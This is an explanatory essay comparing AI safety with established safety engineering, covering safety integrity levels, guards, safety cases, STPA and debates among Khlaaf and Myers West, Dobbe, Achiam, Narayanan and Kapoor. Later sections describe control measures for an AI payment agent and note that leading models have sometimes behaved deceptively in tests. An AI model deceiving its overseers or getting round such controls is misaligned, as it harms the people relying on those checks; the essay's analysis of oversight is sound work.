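# AI safety compared with software and control-system safety engineering

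## How safety assurance works for software and control systems

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from harming people and their surroundings. It developed around aircraft, nuclear reactors, railways and chemical plants, where a single mistake can kill many people. Since about 1980 it has increasingly dealt with software, because software now helps to fly aircraft and shut down reactors. The discipline consists of design and *assurance*. Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough, in a form that a sceptical outsider can check before anyone depends on the system.

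Artificial intelligence is a new and awkward subject for these methods. Companies build AI models into cars, medical software and weapons, and they sell general-purpose models to customers whose uses they cannot foresee. Some safety engineers hold that AI should meet the same standards as other critical systems. Many AI researchers answer that advanced AI is a larger and different kind of problem, while others expect the established methods to carry over only in part. The two communities also use the word "safety" differently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that AI researchers use it to cover a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems use it to mean the absence of unacceptable harm from a system to the people and things around it.

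### Control loops, and what software changed

Most safety-critical software is part of a *control loop*. A sensor measures a physical process, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a command, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries it out. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats. A thermostat and a boiler form one such loop. In a hypothetical chemical plant, another loop might control a steel vessel that holds a flammable liquid under pressure. A gauge measures the liquid level, and a computer compares it with the desired level and adjusts a valve on the feed pipe. The vessel also needs an automatic shutdown that stops the feed when the control loop goes wrong.

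Before software, most failures were physical breakdowns. A valve fails because it corrodes or its spring weakens, and engineers can estimate the probability of such failures by counting them across thousands of valves. Software failures are caused by design faults. If a program mishandles some combination of inputs, the fault has been there since the programmer wrote the code, and every copy has it, but it has no effect until those inputs occur. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the main standards in this field, therefore classes software failures as systematic and uses the word "random" only for hardware. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, reports the distinction without fully endorsing it.

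Software does not wear out, so replacing it on a schedule does not prevent failures, and an identical spare copy will repeat the fault. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that testing also supports narrower conclusions about software than about physical objects, whose behaviour is continuous and can be inferred widely from a few samples. A beam that holds ten tonnes and thirty tonnes will hold twenty, but a program that handles 10 and 30 correctly may still crash on 20.

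Software also separated reliability from safety, which had usually gone together. A system is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and safe if its behavior doesn't cause harm in the world. A car that never starts is unreliable but safe. The more dangerous case is a system that is reliable but unsafe, and the National Research Council's example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the runway but is dangerous in the air, so the software blocked it unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The aircraft aquaplaned, and the pilots had no reverse thrust for nine seconds. It overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died. The software had met its specification, but the specification wrongly assumed that an aircraft whose landing gear was not compressed must be in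 the air.

### The eight steps, applied to the vessel

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the traditional safety assurance process used for aircraft flight controls in eight steps. The same steps apply equally well to a chemical vessel.

Engineers begin with the *environment*, a description of the world in which the system will work. For the vessel, this covers the liquid and how violently it turns to vapour, the pressure the steel can take, the strength of the feed pump, and the sensors and the ways each can fail. It also covers the operators, who walk past on patrol and fill the vessel by hand when the plant starts up. Engineers then write the *system requirements*, which state what the system must do in that world but not how. The vessel must hold enough liquid to supply the next unit, at a pressure within a certain range.

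The next step is *hazard analysis*. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and beginners tend to confuse it with its causes. For example, "the pressure exceeds what the vessel can hold" is a hazard, and a stuck gauge is one possible cause. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise defining hazards as states that the designers can influence. Designers cannot choose the wind direction on the day of a toxic release, but they can prevent the release. For the vessel, the analysts notice that overfilling is more dangerous than it sounds, because once liquid fills the vessel completely, no cushion of gas remains and the pump pushes directly on the steel.

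Engineers derive *safety requirements* from the hazards. These requirements constrain what the system may do and limit how often its protection may fail. In civil aviation they can be very strict, such as the requirement that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe. *Functional safety* (2003), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of the IEC's guidance for process plants, gives a typical requirement for a vessel, which is to prevent the pressure from exceeding 100 bar.

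*Validation* checks that the requirements, and later the specification, are right for the system's real use. Engineers ask whether the safety requirements address every hazard on the list, and then whether the remedies have added new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire in an aircraft's electronics bay. The remedy is a fire-suppression system, which can itself fail, so engineers must analyse it too. On the vessel, a feed valve that closes suddenly may leave the pump pushing against a closed pipe. The team adds each new hazard to the list, revises the requirements and repeats the analysis until it finds no more.

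The *specification* states how the system must behave to meet its requirements. The IEC's guidance also gives an example of a specification, which is to close the valve within five seconds when the pressure reaches 100 bar. This example shows why validation is needed, because a system could meet the specification and still fail the requirement. If the pressure is still rising at 100 bar, it will exceed 100 bar while the valve closes. If the pump can add one bar per second, the shutdown must act below 95 bar, and a careful engineer might choose 90.

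The National Research Council distinguishes a requirement, which concerns the physical world, from a specification, which concerns the software's inputs and outputs. Showing that software that meets its specification will also satisfy the requirement takes facts about the environment. For example, if the valve closes within five seconds at 90 bar, the pump adds at most one bar per second, and the gauge is accurate, then the pressure stays below 100 bar. A computer can in principle check that a program meets its specification, but someone who knows the pump has to judge whether it really adds at most one bar per second.

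*Verification* means checking that the system matches its specification. Engineers review the code, run tools that search it for errors, and test it. Occasionally they use *formal verification*, a computer-checked mathematical proof. The last step is the *assurance case* (or safety case), a single argument that combines the results of all these steps and is used to decide whether the vessel may go into service.

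Of the eight, verification sounds the most like work for software engineers, and it has the best record. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, even though the methods are elementary and involve very little formal proof. They trace the accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to validation and the steps that feed into it. The aircraft industry pays for slow and expensive checking, so its record doesn't justify less checking elsewhere. But it does show that once the checking is good, the hard part is validation and the steps that feed into it.

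### How rarely may the shutdown fail?

An engineer can't use a requirement such as "the shutdown must work" without a number. IEC 61511, the IEC's (2003) standard for process plants, sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. If a function acts only when something goes wrong, like the vessel's shutdown, its level limits the probability that it fails each time it is needed. If a function runs continuously, its level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

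| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At SIL 1 a function may fail as often as once in ten demands, and at SIL 4 at most once in ten thousand. In continuous use, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. One device can need very different limits for different failures. The National Research Council suggests that a railway signal might be allowed to wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, which only delays a train, but to wrongly show "go" only once in 100 million hours. SIL 4 is so hard to reach and maintain that the IEC tells designers to avoid it where they can. If the analysis calls for SIL 4, they should first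 consider changing the plant.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a way to work out which level the vessel needs. The analyst estimates how often something starts to go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each protection fails. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through a similar vessel, and its figures will do for the invented one. The company wants at most one death in a million years from a burst vessel. The vessel can overfill if the ordinary control loop fails or if an operator makes a mistake during one of the two manual fillings each year.

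| | Control loop fails | Operator errs at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Times per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High-level alarm does not help | 1 | 0.1 |
| Separate pressure-control loop does not help | 1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Somebody is close enough to die | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The alarm and the pressure-control loop each get a 1 in the first column because they run on the same computer system as the level control, and a cautious analyst assumes that if that system has just failed, they fail too. Beedle also assumes that an overfilled vessel always bursts and that the vapour always ignites. The two causes add up to 0.00012 deaths a year, against a target of 0.000001. The shutdown has to reduce the rate to the target, so its probability of failure may be at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.00012, or about 0.0083. That is one failure in 120 demands, which falls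 in SIL 2.

It only just falls there, however, since SIL 1 begins at 0.01, and Beedle's main point is that the result changes easily. If the two control loops use separate electronics cards, so that one fault is very unlikely to stop both, the analyst can credit the pressure loop in the first column as well. The total then drops to 0.00003, and SIL 1 is enough. The figure of 0.1 failures a year for the control loop is also cautious. It comes from an IEC rule that analysts may not assume an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours. A large site may have 200 such loops, and at that rate one of them would fail dangerously every couple of weeks. Beedle doubts that this matches operators' experience.

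Such numbers can also be too optimistic. Leveson and Thomas recall an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. SIL figures also do not strictly apply to software. Ladkin explains that the IEC attaches them to whole safety functions, which always include some hardware, and to random failures. For the program inside the shutdown, the level mainly determines how demanding the development and checking must be. The IEC acknowledges in a note that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. A SIL is best read as a statement of how much care a function needs, with a number that is more reliable for the valve than for the code.

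The target also needs a justification. British practice is to keep risk *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. A risk above an upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. For a worker's risk of death at work, the Health and Safety Executive sets the limits at one in a thousand and one in a million per year.

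Beedle warns that companies often use the one-in-a-million figure in the calculation for a single event, although the official limits cover everything that might kill a given worker. He calculates that a company could still justify spending about £80,000 to reduce an event with a yearly frequency of one in 10,000. At one in 100,000, the justifiable sum falls to about £4,000, which buys little engineering. With a target of one in 100,000, the vessel's shutdown needs only SIL 1, and the money for SIL 2 might save more lives if spent elsewhere on the site.

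### Guards

The vessel's shutdown is an example of a *guard*, a simple, well-checked component that monitors a complex one and blocks or overrides unsafe actions. The ordinary control program may be long and complicated. It balances the vessel against the rest of the plant, and engineers adjust it every few months. The guard only compares one pressure with the number 90, so a team can examine it far more thoroughly than it could ever examine the controller. If the guard works, a fault in the controller leads to a costly shutdown instead of a fire.

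Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where finding a good action is difficult but checking one is easier. Guards work better when a few outside measurements can define the safe region. The protection system of a nuclear reactor, for instance, relies on temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, and needs no detailed model of the core.

A guard must be separate from what it guards. If the controller and the shutdown system share one pressure gauge, a fault in that gauge can both cause the emergency and disable the response to it. This is the simplest form of *common-cause failure*. The IEC therefore calls for protection to be kept separate from ordinary control, or for an analysis showing that the sharing does no harm. A guard also needs a safe state to put the system into. For the vessel, this is a closed feed valve. An aircraft at ten thousand metres has no such state, so its flight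 controls have to keep working.

The designers also can't simply make the guard more sensitive. The IEC requires them to state how many false shutdowns the plant can accept. Each false shutdown stops production and leads to a restart, when operators fill the vessel by hand and make the mistakes included in the calculation above.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is needed because the many documents this work produces are not convincing on their own. The main claim might be that this shutdown, on this vessel, with this liquid and a test every year, will fail on fewer than one demand in 120. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones: the gauge reads correctly, the program sends the command, and the valve closes in time. Each smaller claim is supported by evidence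 such as test records, code reviews or failure data from similar valves.

The weak point is usually the step from evidence to claim. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what people measured from what they want to conclude. Suppose technicians closed the valve 300 times on a bench and it worked every time. The useful claim is that the valve will close in service after eleven idle months with a sticky liquid in the pipe. Inferring that from the bench tests requires a theory about valves and liquids that people have reason to trust.

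Doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *defeaters*, therefore go into the case as well. "The bench tests used clean water" is a defeater, and the team must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the chief hazards of assurance, and people who want the plant to open are prone to both when they write the argument. They also want separate judgements of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment.

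A safety case differs from a certificate showing that a team followed the rules. The National Research Council worries that when a standard prescribes a process, developers may follow it and declare the product dependable without direct evidence. It prefers to let developers choose their methods and require them to prove that the product is dependable. Its rule of thumb is that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it, because an argument that is too complicated to review doesn't protect anyone.

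The case also has to remain valid after the plant starts operating. The vessel's calculation assumes that the plant will need the shutdown about once in ten years. If control-loop failures turn out to trigger it five times a year, the calculated risk is about forty times the target, even if every part works as specified. The National Research Council describes a protection system in this position and advises taking it out of service, or protecting the plant in some other way, until someone has re-examined the case.

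### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

Safety assurance depends on finding the hazards and their causes. The older methods focus mainly on parts that break. *Fault tree analysis* starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to produce it. *Failure modes and effects analysis* starts from each part and traces the effects of its failure. Leveson and Thomas argue that these methods miss accidents in which nothing breaks. As an alternative, they propose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that treats safety as a control problem and looks for commands that are dangerous in context.

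The analysts first define the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that lead to them, and the constraints that follow. Each constraint requires the opposite of a hazard, so "the pressure exceeds what the vessel can hold" becomes "the pressure must stay below what the vessel can hold". Next they draw the *control structure*, a diagram of which people and components control which others, and what feedback they get back. For the vessel, it runs from the site managers through the operators and the control computer to the feed valve, with the shutdown alongside.

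In the third step, the analyst identifies when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. A command may be missing when the plant needs it, or given when it does harm. It may also come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Whether a command is unsafe depends on context. In the worked example in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, opening a train door is dangerous while the train is moving, and failing to open it is dangerous when passengers must evacuate. On the vessel, one unsafe command is an operator reset that reopens the feed while the vessel is still full.

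The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could occur. For example, a technician bypasses the shutdown to test the gauge, the shift changes, and the next crew begins to fill the vessel with the bypass still on. Every component has worked as designed, so a list of broken parts would not include this scenario. Identifying it leads to a new requirement, perhaps that a bypass must cancel itself after an hour.

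The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the standard example. The software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs also triggered those sensors. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software requirements did not include it. The program switched the engines off 40 metres above the ground. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes this as an unsafe command (engines off, in flight) caused by a false *process model*. A process model is the controller's internal record of the state of the thing it controls, and in this case it showed the lander already on the ground.

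Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading developers, and for details they cite presentations at their own university's workshops, so the claim deserves some caution. Still, the accidents they describe are real, and a search for broken parts would miss several of them. STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so it cannot replace the probability calculations behind a SIL. It also depends on the analysts' imagination, most of all in the last step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure for that step, partly because newcomers get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

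### Who approves the result

On a chemical site, the first independent assessor may well work for the same company. The IEC's guidance calls for an assessment before the plant introduces the hazard, by someone independent of the project and senior enough that managers will take their objections seriously. The guidance distinguishes this assessor, who judges whether the procedures were good enough, from an auditor, who checks whether people followed them.

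Aircraft need government approval, which in the United States comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it does not certify software separately. It examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in the environment, so a program without an environment has no hazards to assess. Clean code and good testing are always desirable, but they do not make a program safe for a use that nobody has described.

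Software that is reliable in one system can fail in another, and the usual example is the European rocket Ariane 5. Its builders reused guidance software that had been dependable in Ariane 4, but the new rocket's flight conditions violated the software's assumptions, and the rocket failed catastrophically. Changes within one product carry a similar risk. The National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one, because a local change can alter how untouched code behaves, so engineers need to re-examine the evidence after each change.

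Regulators and assessors rely on published standards. Many of these derive from IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), which covers electronic safety functions in general. Committees have adapted it for single industries, as in IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. ISO 26262 has its own four grades, which take into account whether a driver could still keep control after a failure. DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft and, for the most critical programs, requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

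None of these documents can settle how much risk people should bear, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a social and political question. The answers are inconsistent, since people tolerate deaths on the road that they would never accept in aviation. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He also thought that in a democracy, technologists should quantify the risk and leave others to decide whether to accept it.

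## The view that AI should meet the standards other critical systems already meet

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it, two jobs that Starr wanted to keep apart, and that they do neither in a way that a reactor or aircraft engineer would recognise. Others hold milder versions of the same view, that AI is a critical technology like those before it and its developers have neglected solutions that already exist.

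The people who hold this view disagree about much else. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, regard talk of AI wiping out humanity as speculation that excuses weak standards. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he worries about that outcome. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can calculate the risks of AI in advance. Their arguments rest on different premises, and progress in AI since 2025 has weakened some of them but not others.

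### Society sets a limit, and engineers show that the system meets it

Khlaaf and Myers West insist that safety work follow a set order. A society first decides how much risk it will bear from a technology, which they call its *risk tolerance*. That tolerance determines a *risk threshold*, a level of exposure above which somebody must act. A safety integrity level is one such threshold. Engineers then study a specific system in a specific use and gather evidence that it stays below the threshold.

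Calculation alone cannot determine how much risk is tolerable. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause the same total number of lost days, but Starr observed that a society that cares about individuals will judge the first accident worse, because each additional day harms the same person more than the last. He thought that autocracies and armies consider mainly the total, while democracies also consider the harm to each individual. Choosing between these measures is a political decision, which is why Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and civil society to make it.

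*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposes an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of one per 100 million (10⁻⁸). For a million people exposed to the risk, the limit allows 100 deaths a year and the target allows one a century. (The paper's abstract converts the target to 0.1 deaths a year per million, which is ten times too high, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat the error.) Starr set the target at a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Because people living near a plant bear most of its risk, he also wanted them to be compensated as part of the plant's operating costs.

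The wide gap between target and limit was deliberate. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk only by calculating it from the design, and the calculation may be badly wrong. If they aim for 10⁻⁸ but underestimate the risk a thousandfold, the true risk is 10⁻⁵, still a tenth of the limit.

Other experts disagreed with Starr and with each other. *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982), a study for the RAND Corporation, compared about 90 proposals. Solomon and Nelson found little consensus, and proposals that differed by orders of magnitude often had equally plausible justifications. They also suspected that a range as wide as Starr's could obscure any benefit of a numerical limit. The table compares Starr's figures with those of the government's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an industry group, and those the regulator eventually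 chose. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the committee's and the regulator's cover only early deaths, while Starr's include later cancer deaths.

| Proposal | Goal, yearly risk of death to a person near the plant | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr, 1981 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1980 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, 1981 | 10⁻⁵ | none given |
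| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983 | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | none given |

If accidents of all kinds kill about one American in 2,000 each year, the regulator's figure comes to one in two million, which is between Starr's two numbers.

The history of that figure only partly supports Khlaaf and Myers West. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes a fairly open process. The commission held two workshops in 1981 with industry, universities and public interest groups, asked for public comment in 1982, and tried the goals out in 1983 before finalizing them in 1986. Starr by then worked at the electricity industry's research institute, but the commission did not adopt his numbers. A public body set the limit, much as his own principle required.

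Congress required "adequate protection" from nuclear power in 1954 without defining it, and until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the risk of an ordinary American reactor. The United States had been licensing reactors for two decades, using engineering judgement and pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents, when the regulator's advisers asked for a numerical risk limit in May 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A technology can therefore have serious safety engineering long before it has an agreed threshold. However, nuclear power had an authority that could refuse a licence throughout this period, which general-purpose AI mostly has not had.

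### Old words for new tests

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, without a threshold, AI companies measure *capabilities*, meaning what a model can do on some set of tasks, and choose their own limits. They call this "safety revisionism" because the companies have kept the terms of safety engineering but changed what they mean.

AI developers use "red-teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which they then train it to avoid. In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and respond. The closest practice in safety engineering is stress testing, in which engineers push a system to the limits of its stated operating conditions. A model without a stated use has no such limits, so testers cannot say what they have covered. The meaning of "safety case" has changed too. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a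 target somebody else has set, but Khlaaf and Myers West found that Google DeepMind's policy for its most capable models uses one to help set the target. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when the company gives neither a probability nor a definition of catastrophe.

They worry most about military buyers, who may see familiar words and assume that a product meets military standards. One of their examples is an Israeli algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from the phones connected to nearby masts. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A more capable model would not fix this, because the mistake is in inferring the number of civilians from the connected phones.

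Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the threshold, arguing that AI fails in ways that people do not. They cite criticism, from research on driverless cars, of misleading comparisons with human drivers that excuse poor reliability. An average over millions of miles gives a regulator little warning of a mistake that no human driver would make. The average still matters, because if driverless cars really did injure far fewer people than human drivers do, using them would prevent many injuries.

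Some of this argument depended on the AI of early 2025. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that the networks behind current models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, but AI models have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They also cited poor accuracy in Arabic and other languages. Such error rates go out of date quickly, and someone has to measure them again for each new model and each use. Their complaint about thresholds still applies. There is still no agreed figure for how much harm from AI a society will accept, and a higher score on a general test doesn't provide one. If anything, the lack of a figure matters more now, because people give better models more consequential work.

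Their weakest point is treating the possibility that a model might pursue aims its developers never intended as unverifiable, and therefore outside the scope of safety analysis. Hazard analysis exists to identify possible hazards before anyone has seen them happen. An analyst could accept everything else in their paper and still include this one.

### Safety beyond the model

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds from the standpoint of system safety to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of AI risks by a large panel of experts. Roel Dobbe trained as a control engineer and teaches at Delft University of Technology. He has adapted for AI the lessons of Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*.

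The central lesson is that nobody can make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. Safety is an *emergent* property, meaning it belongs to the whole arrangement of software, people and organisations, not to any one part. A hazard analysis therefore has to cover where people use the system, whom it affects, and the formal and informal rules around it. Controls belong at all of these levels. This is also why Dobbe wants a vocabulary that programmers can share with nurses, managers and regulators, who will be the first to see many of the hazards.

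A hospital tool made by the software company Epic shows what goes wrong when AI isn't held to these standards. It was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recount in *AI as Normal Technology* that the tool looked accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records, but on the ward it becomes available only after the doctor has suspected the illness, when a warning is no longer much use.

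Anyone who drew the ward as a control structure, with the doctor, the patient record and the tool, would have had to ask when each piece of information arrives. A stronger model trained on the same records would probably have learned the same shortcut, so the lesson doesn't depend on how good AI was in 2025. But an analysis that includes institutions and informal habits has no obvious boundary, and it is much easier to carry out for one hospital than for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

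### Achiam: write the specification

In Twitter posts from 2021 and 2022, Achiam criticized other researchers who, like him, fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Steven Byrnes quotes the posts in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can.) Achiam called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practice "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. He expected that if AI researchers adopted practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there".

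He proposed a specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages setting out, area by area, how a model should behave and what error tolerances are acceptable. A hypothetical entry for medical advice might require the model to tell users who describe chest pain spreading to the left arm to call an ambulance, with at most one failure in 10,000 such conversations. It might also allow at most one false alarm in 50 conversations about an ordinary sore muscle.

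The tolerances matter because they give people who disagree about whether the model is safe enough a specific number to disagree about, which they can then measure. Without tolerances, people can treat one alarming transcript as conclusive or dismiss it, depending on their position.

Some evidence suggests that the proposal is workable. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a hazard analysis framework for code-writing language models that Achiam and Khlaaf wrote with three colleagues in 2022. Developers have also started to write long specifications of what a model should do when, for example, someone asks it for medical advice or for a bioweapon. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes writing these as a large part of safety work on current chatbots, and says that they grow as the models improve.

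Achiam's argument assumes that developers can list the areas in which people will use a model, that experts can say in advance what good behaviour is in each, and that a model that meets all the separate tolerances is safe overall. The first two assumptions are at least plausible for a chatbot that answers questions, but less so for a model that acts on its own for days. Byrnes objects that nobody could write the specification for an AI that founds and runs a new kind of company. Another commenter replies that, under Leveson's methods, the specification need only cover the outcomes to prevent and the conditions in which they could occur. The engineers of the chemical vessel did roughly this, since they designed its guard around one dangerous pressure and did not have to specify how to run a plant. The third assumption is the hardest to defend, because in both the Warsaw landing and Mars Polar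 Lander accidents, the software did what its documents specified.

### Ordinary controls for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They expect the same of AI, and they argue that people can keep it under control without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

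Narayanan and Kapoor reject two popular ideas of control as too extreme. One relies on *alignment*, training the model to behave well, and so leaves safety decisions to the model. The other has a person approve every action. In practice, that person either approves actions without properly checking them or slows the product so much that it loses to a less safe competitor. Most of the useful methods lie between these extremes, and Narayanan and Kapoor collect them from system safety, computer security and other fields.

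Imagine an AI agent that pays a company's suppliers. Under the principle of *least privilege*, it gets only the access its task requires, so it can read invoices and prepare payments but cannot add a bank account. A *circuit breaker* stops all payments when the day's total passes £50,000. The system holds each payment for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. Monitoring software sends unusual invoices to a person and lets the rest through. If the agent crashes or returns nonsense, a *fail-safe* leaves the money where it is. Auditors test the system before the company switches it on and every few months afterwards. None of these measures requires anyone to trust the agent or understand why it made a mistake.

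For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment is a good defence against criminals. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from someone trying to steal passwords. Access to the user's files and history could help, but it would break the rule of least privilege and create something new to steal. So they would put the main defences at the receiving end, in spam filters, browsers and staff training.

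Whether such controls will suffice depends on some large claims about the world, and these are not equally secure.

One premise is that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI outperforms people at chess, where speed matters, but they think that in many fields trained people already perform close to the limit set by chance. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting political events. Progress in AI threatens this premise more directly than the others, because each better model tests it again. The result could also be hard to interpret. If the best AI systems matched the best human forecasters, both might have reached the limit set by chance, or AI might be in the process of overtaking people.

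Another claim is that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which leaves time to find the faults. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The American economy still fitted this claim in May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cited average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. The claim is harder to apply to the AI companies themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research only gradually, and argued that the speed of research matters little because the risks come mainly from deployment. But a laboratory that hands much of its research to AI is deploying it in a setting where mistakes could have very serious consequences, and it can do so without waiting for the rest of the economy.

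Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow adoption again when they dismiss the fear that an AI might take an order too literally and do something terrible. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it a more important job. This argument works if a system's behaviour in small tasks predicts its behaviour in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor know that leading models have sometimes behaved deceptively in tests, and they regard this as an engineering problem that better detection can solve.

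They also expect market forces to provide much of the safety, with regulation covering what markets miss. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads and the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and closed. They admit that the market did not reward safety in social media, because its harms are hard to trace to a product. Starr similarly expected self-interest to encourage safety, since a serious accident destroys a very expensive plant. But according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, he left it to the regulator to require measures that protect the public and not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites. The controls on the payment agent protect the company that pays for them, so one can expect it to buy them, but it has less reason to buy controls that protect only other people.

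### Resilience against misuse

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but not their calm about the dangers. Their 2026 reply separates two arguments that readers had confused, one about the pace of adoption and one about misuse. Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their answer to misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

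In practice, resilience means measures such as rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of synthetic biology orders. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer these measures to restricting who may have powerful models. Nuclear controls work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay access by a few months at most, and governments that want a longer delay will have to keep tightening them.

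Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent the automated tools that have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems best. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. AI may upset the balance again, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Defenders did catch up last time, but hospitals could be attacked before they do so again. The comparison with older tools may also be too optimistic. Finding a flaw helps defenders repair it, but exploiting one mostly helps attackers, so an AI that was good at exploiting flaws might favour attackers more than those tools did.

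Kapoor and Narayanan argue that societies could cope with misuse by ordinary means, but they admit that the United States has mostly not used them. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all three. Even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing, they saw no concrete federal action.

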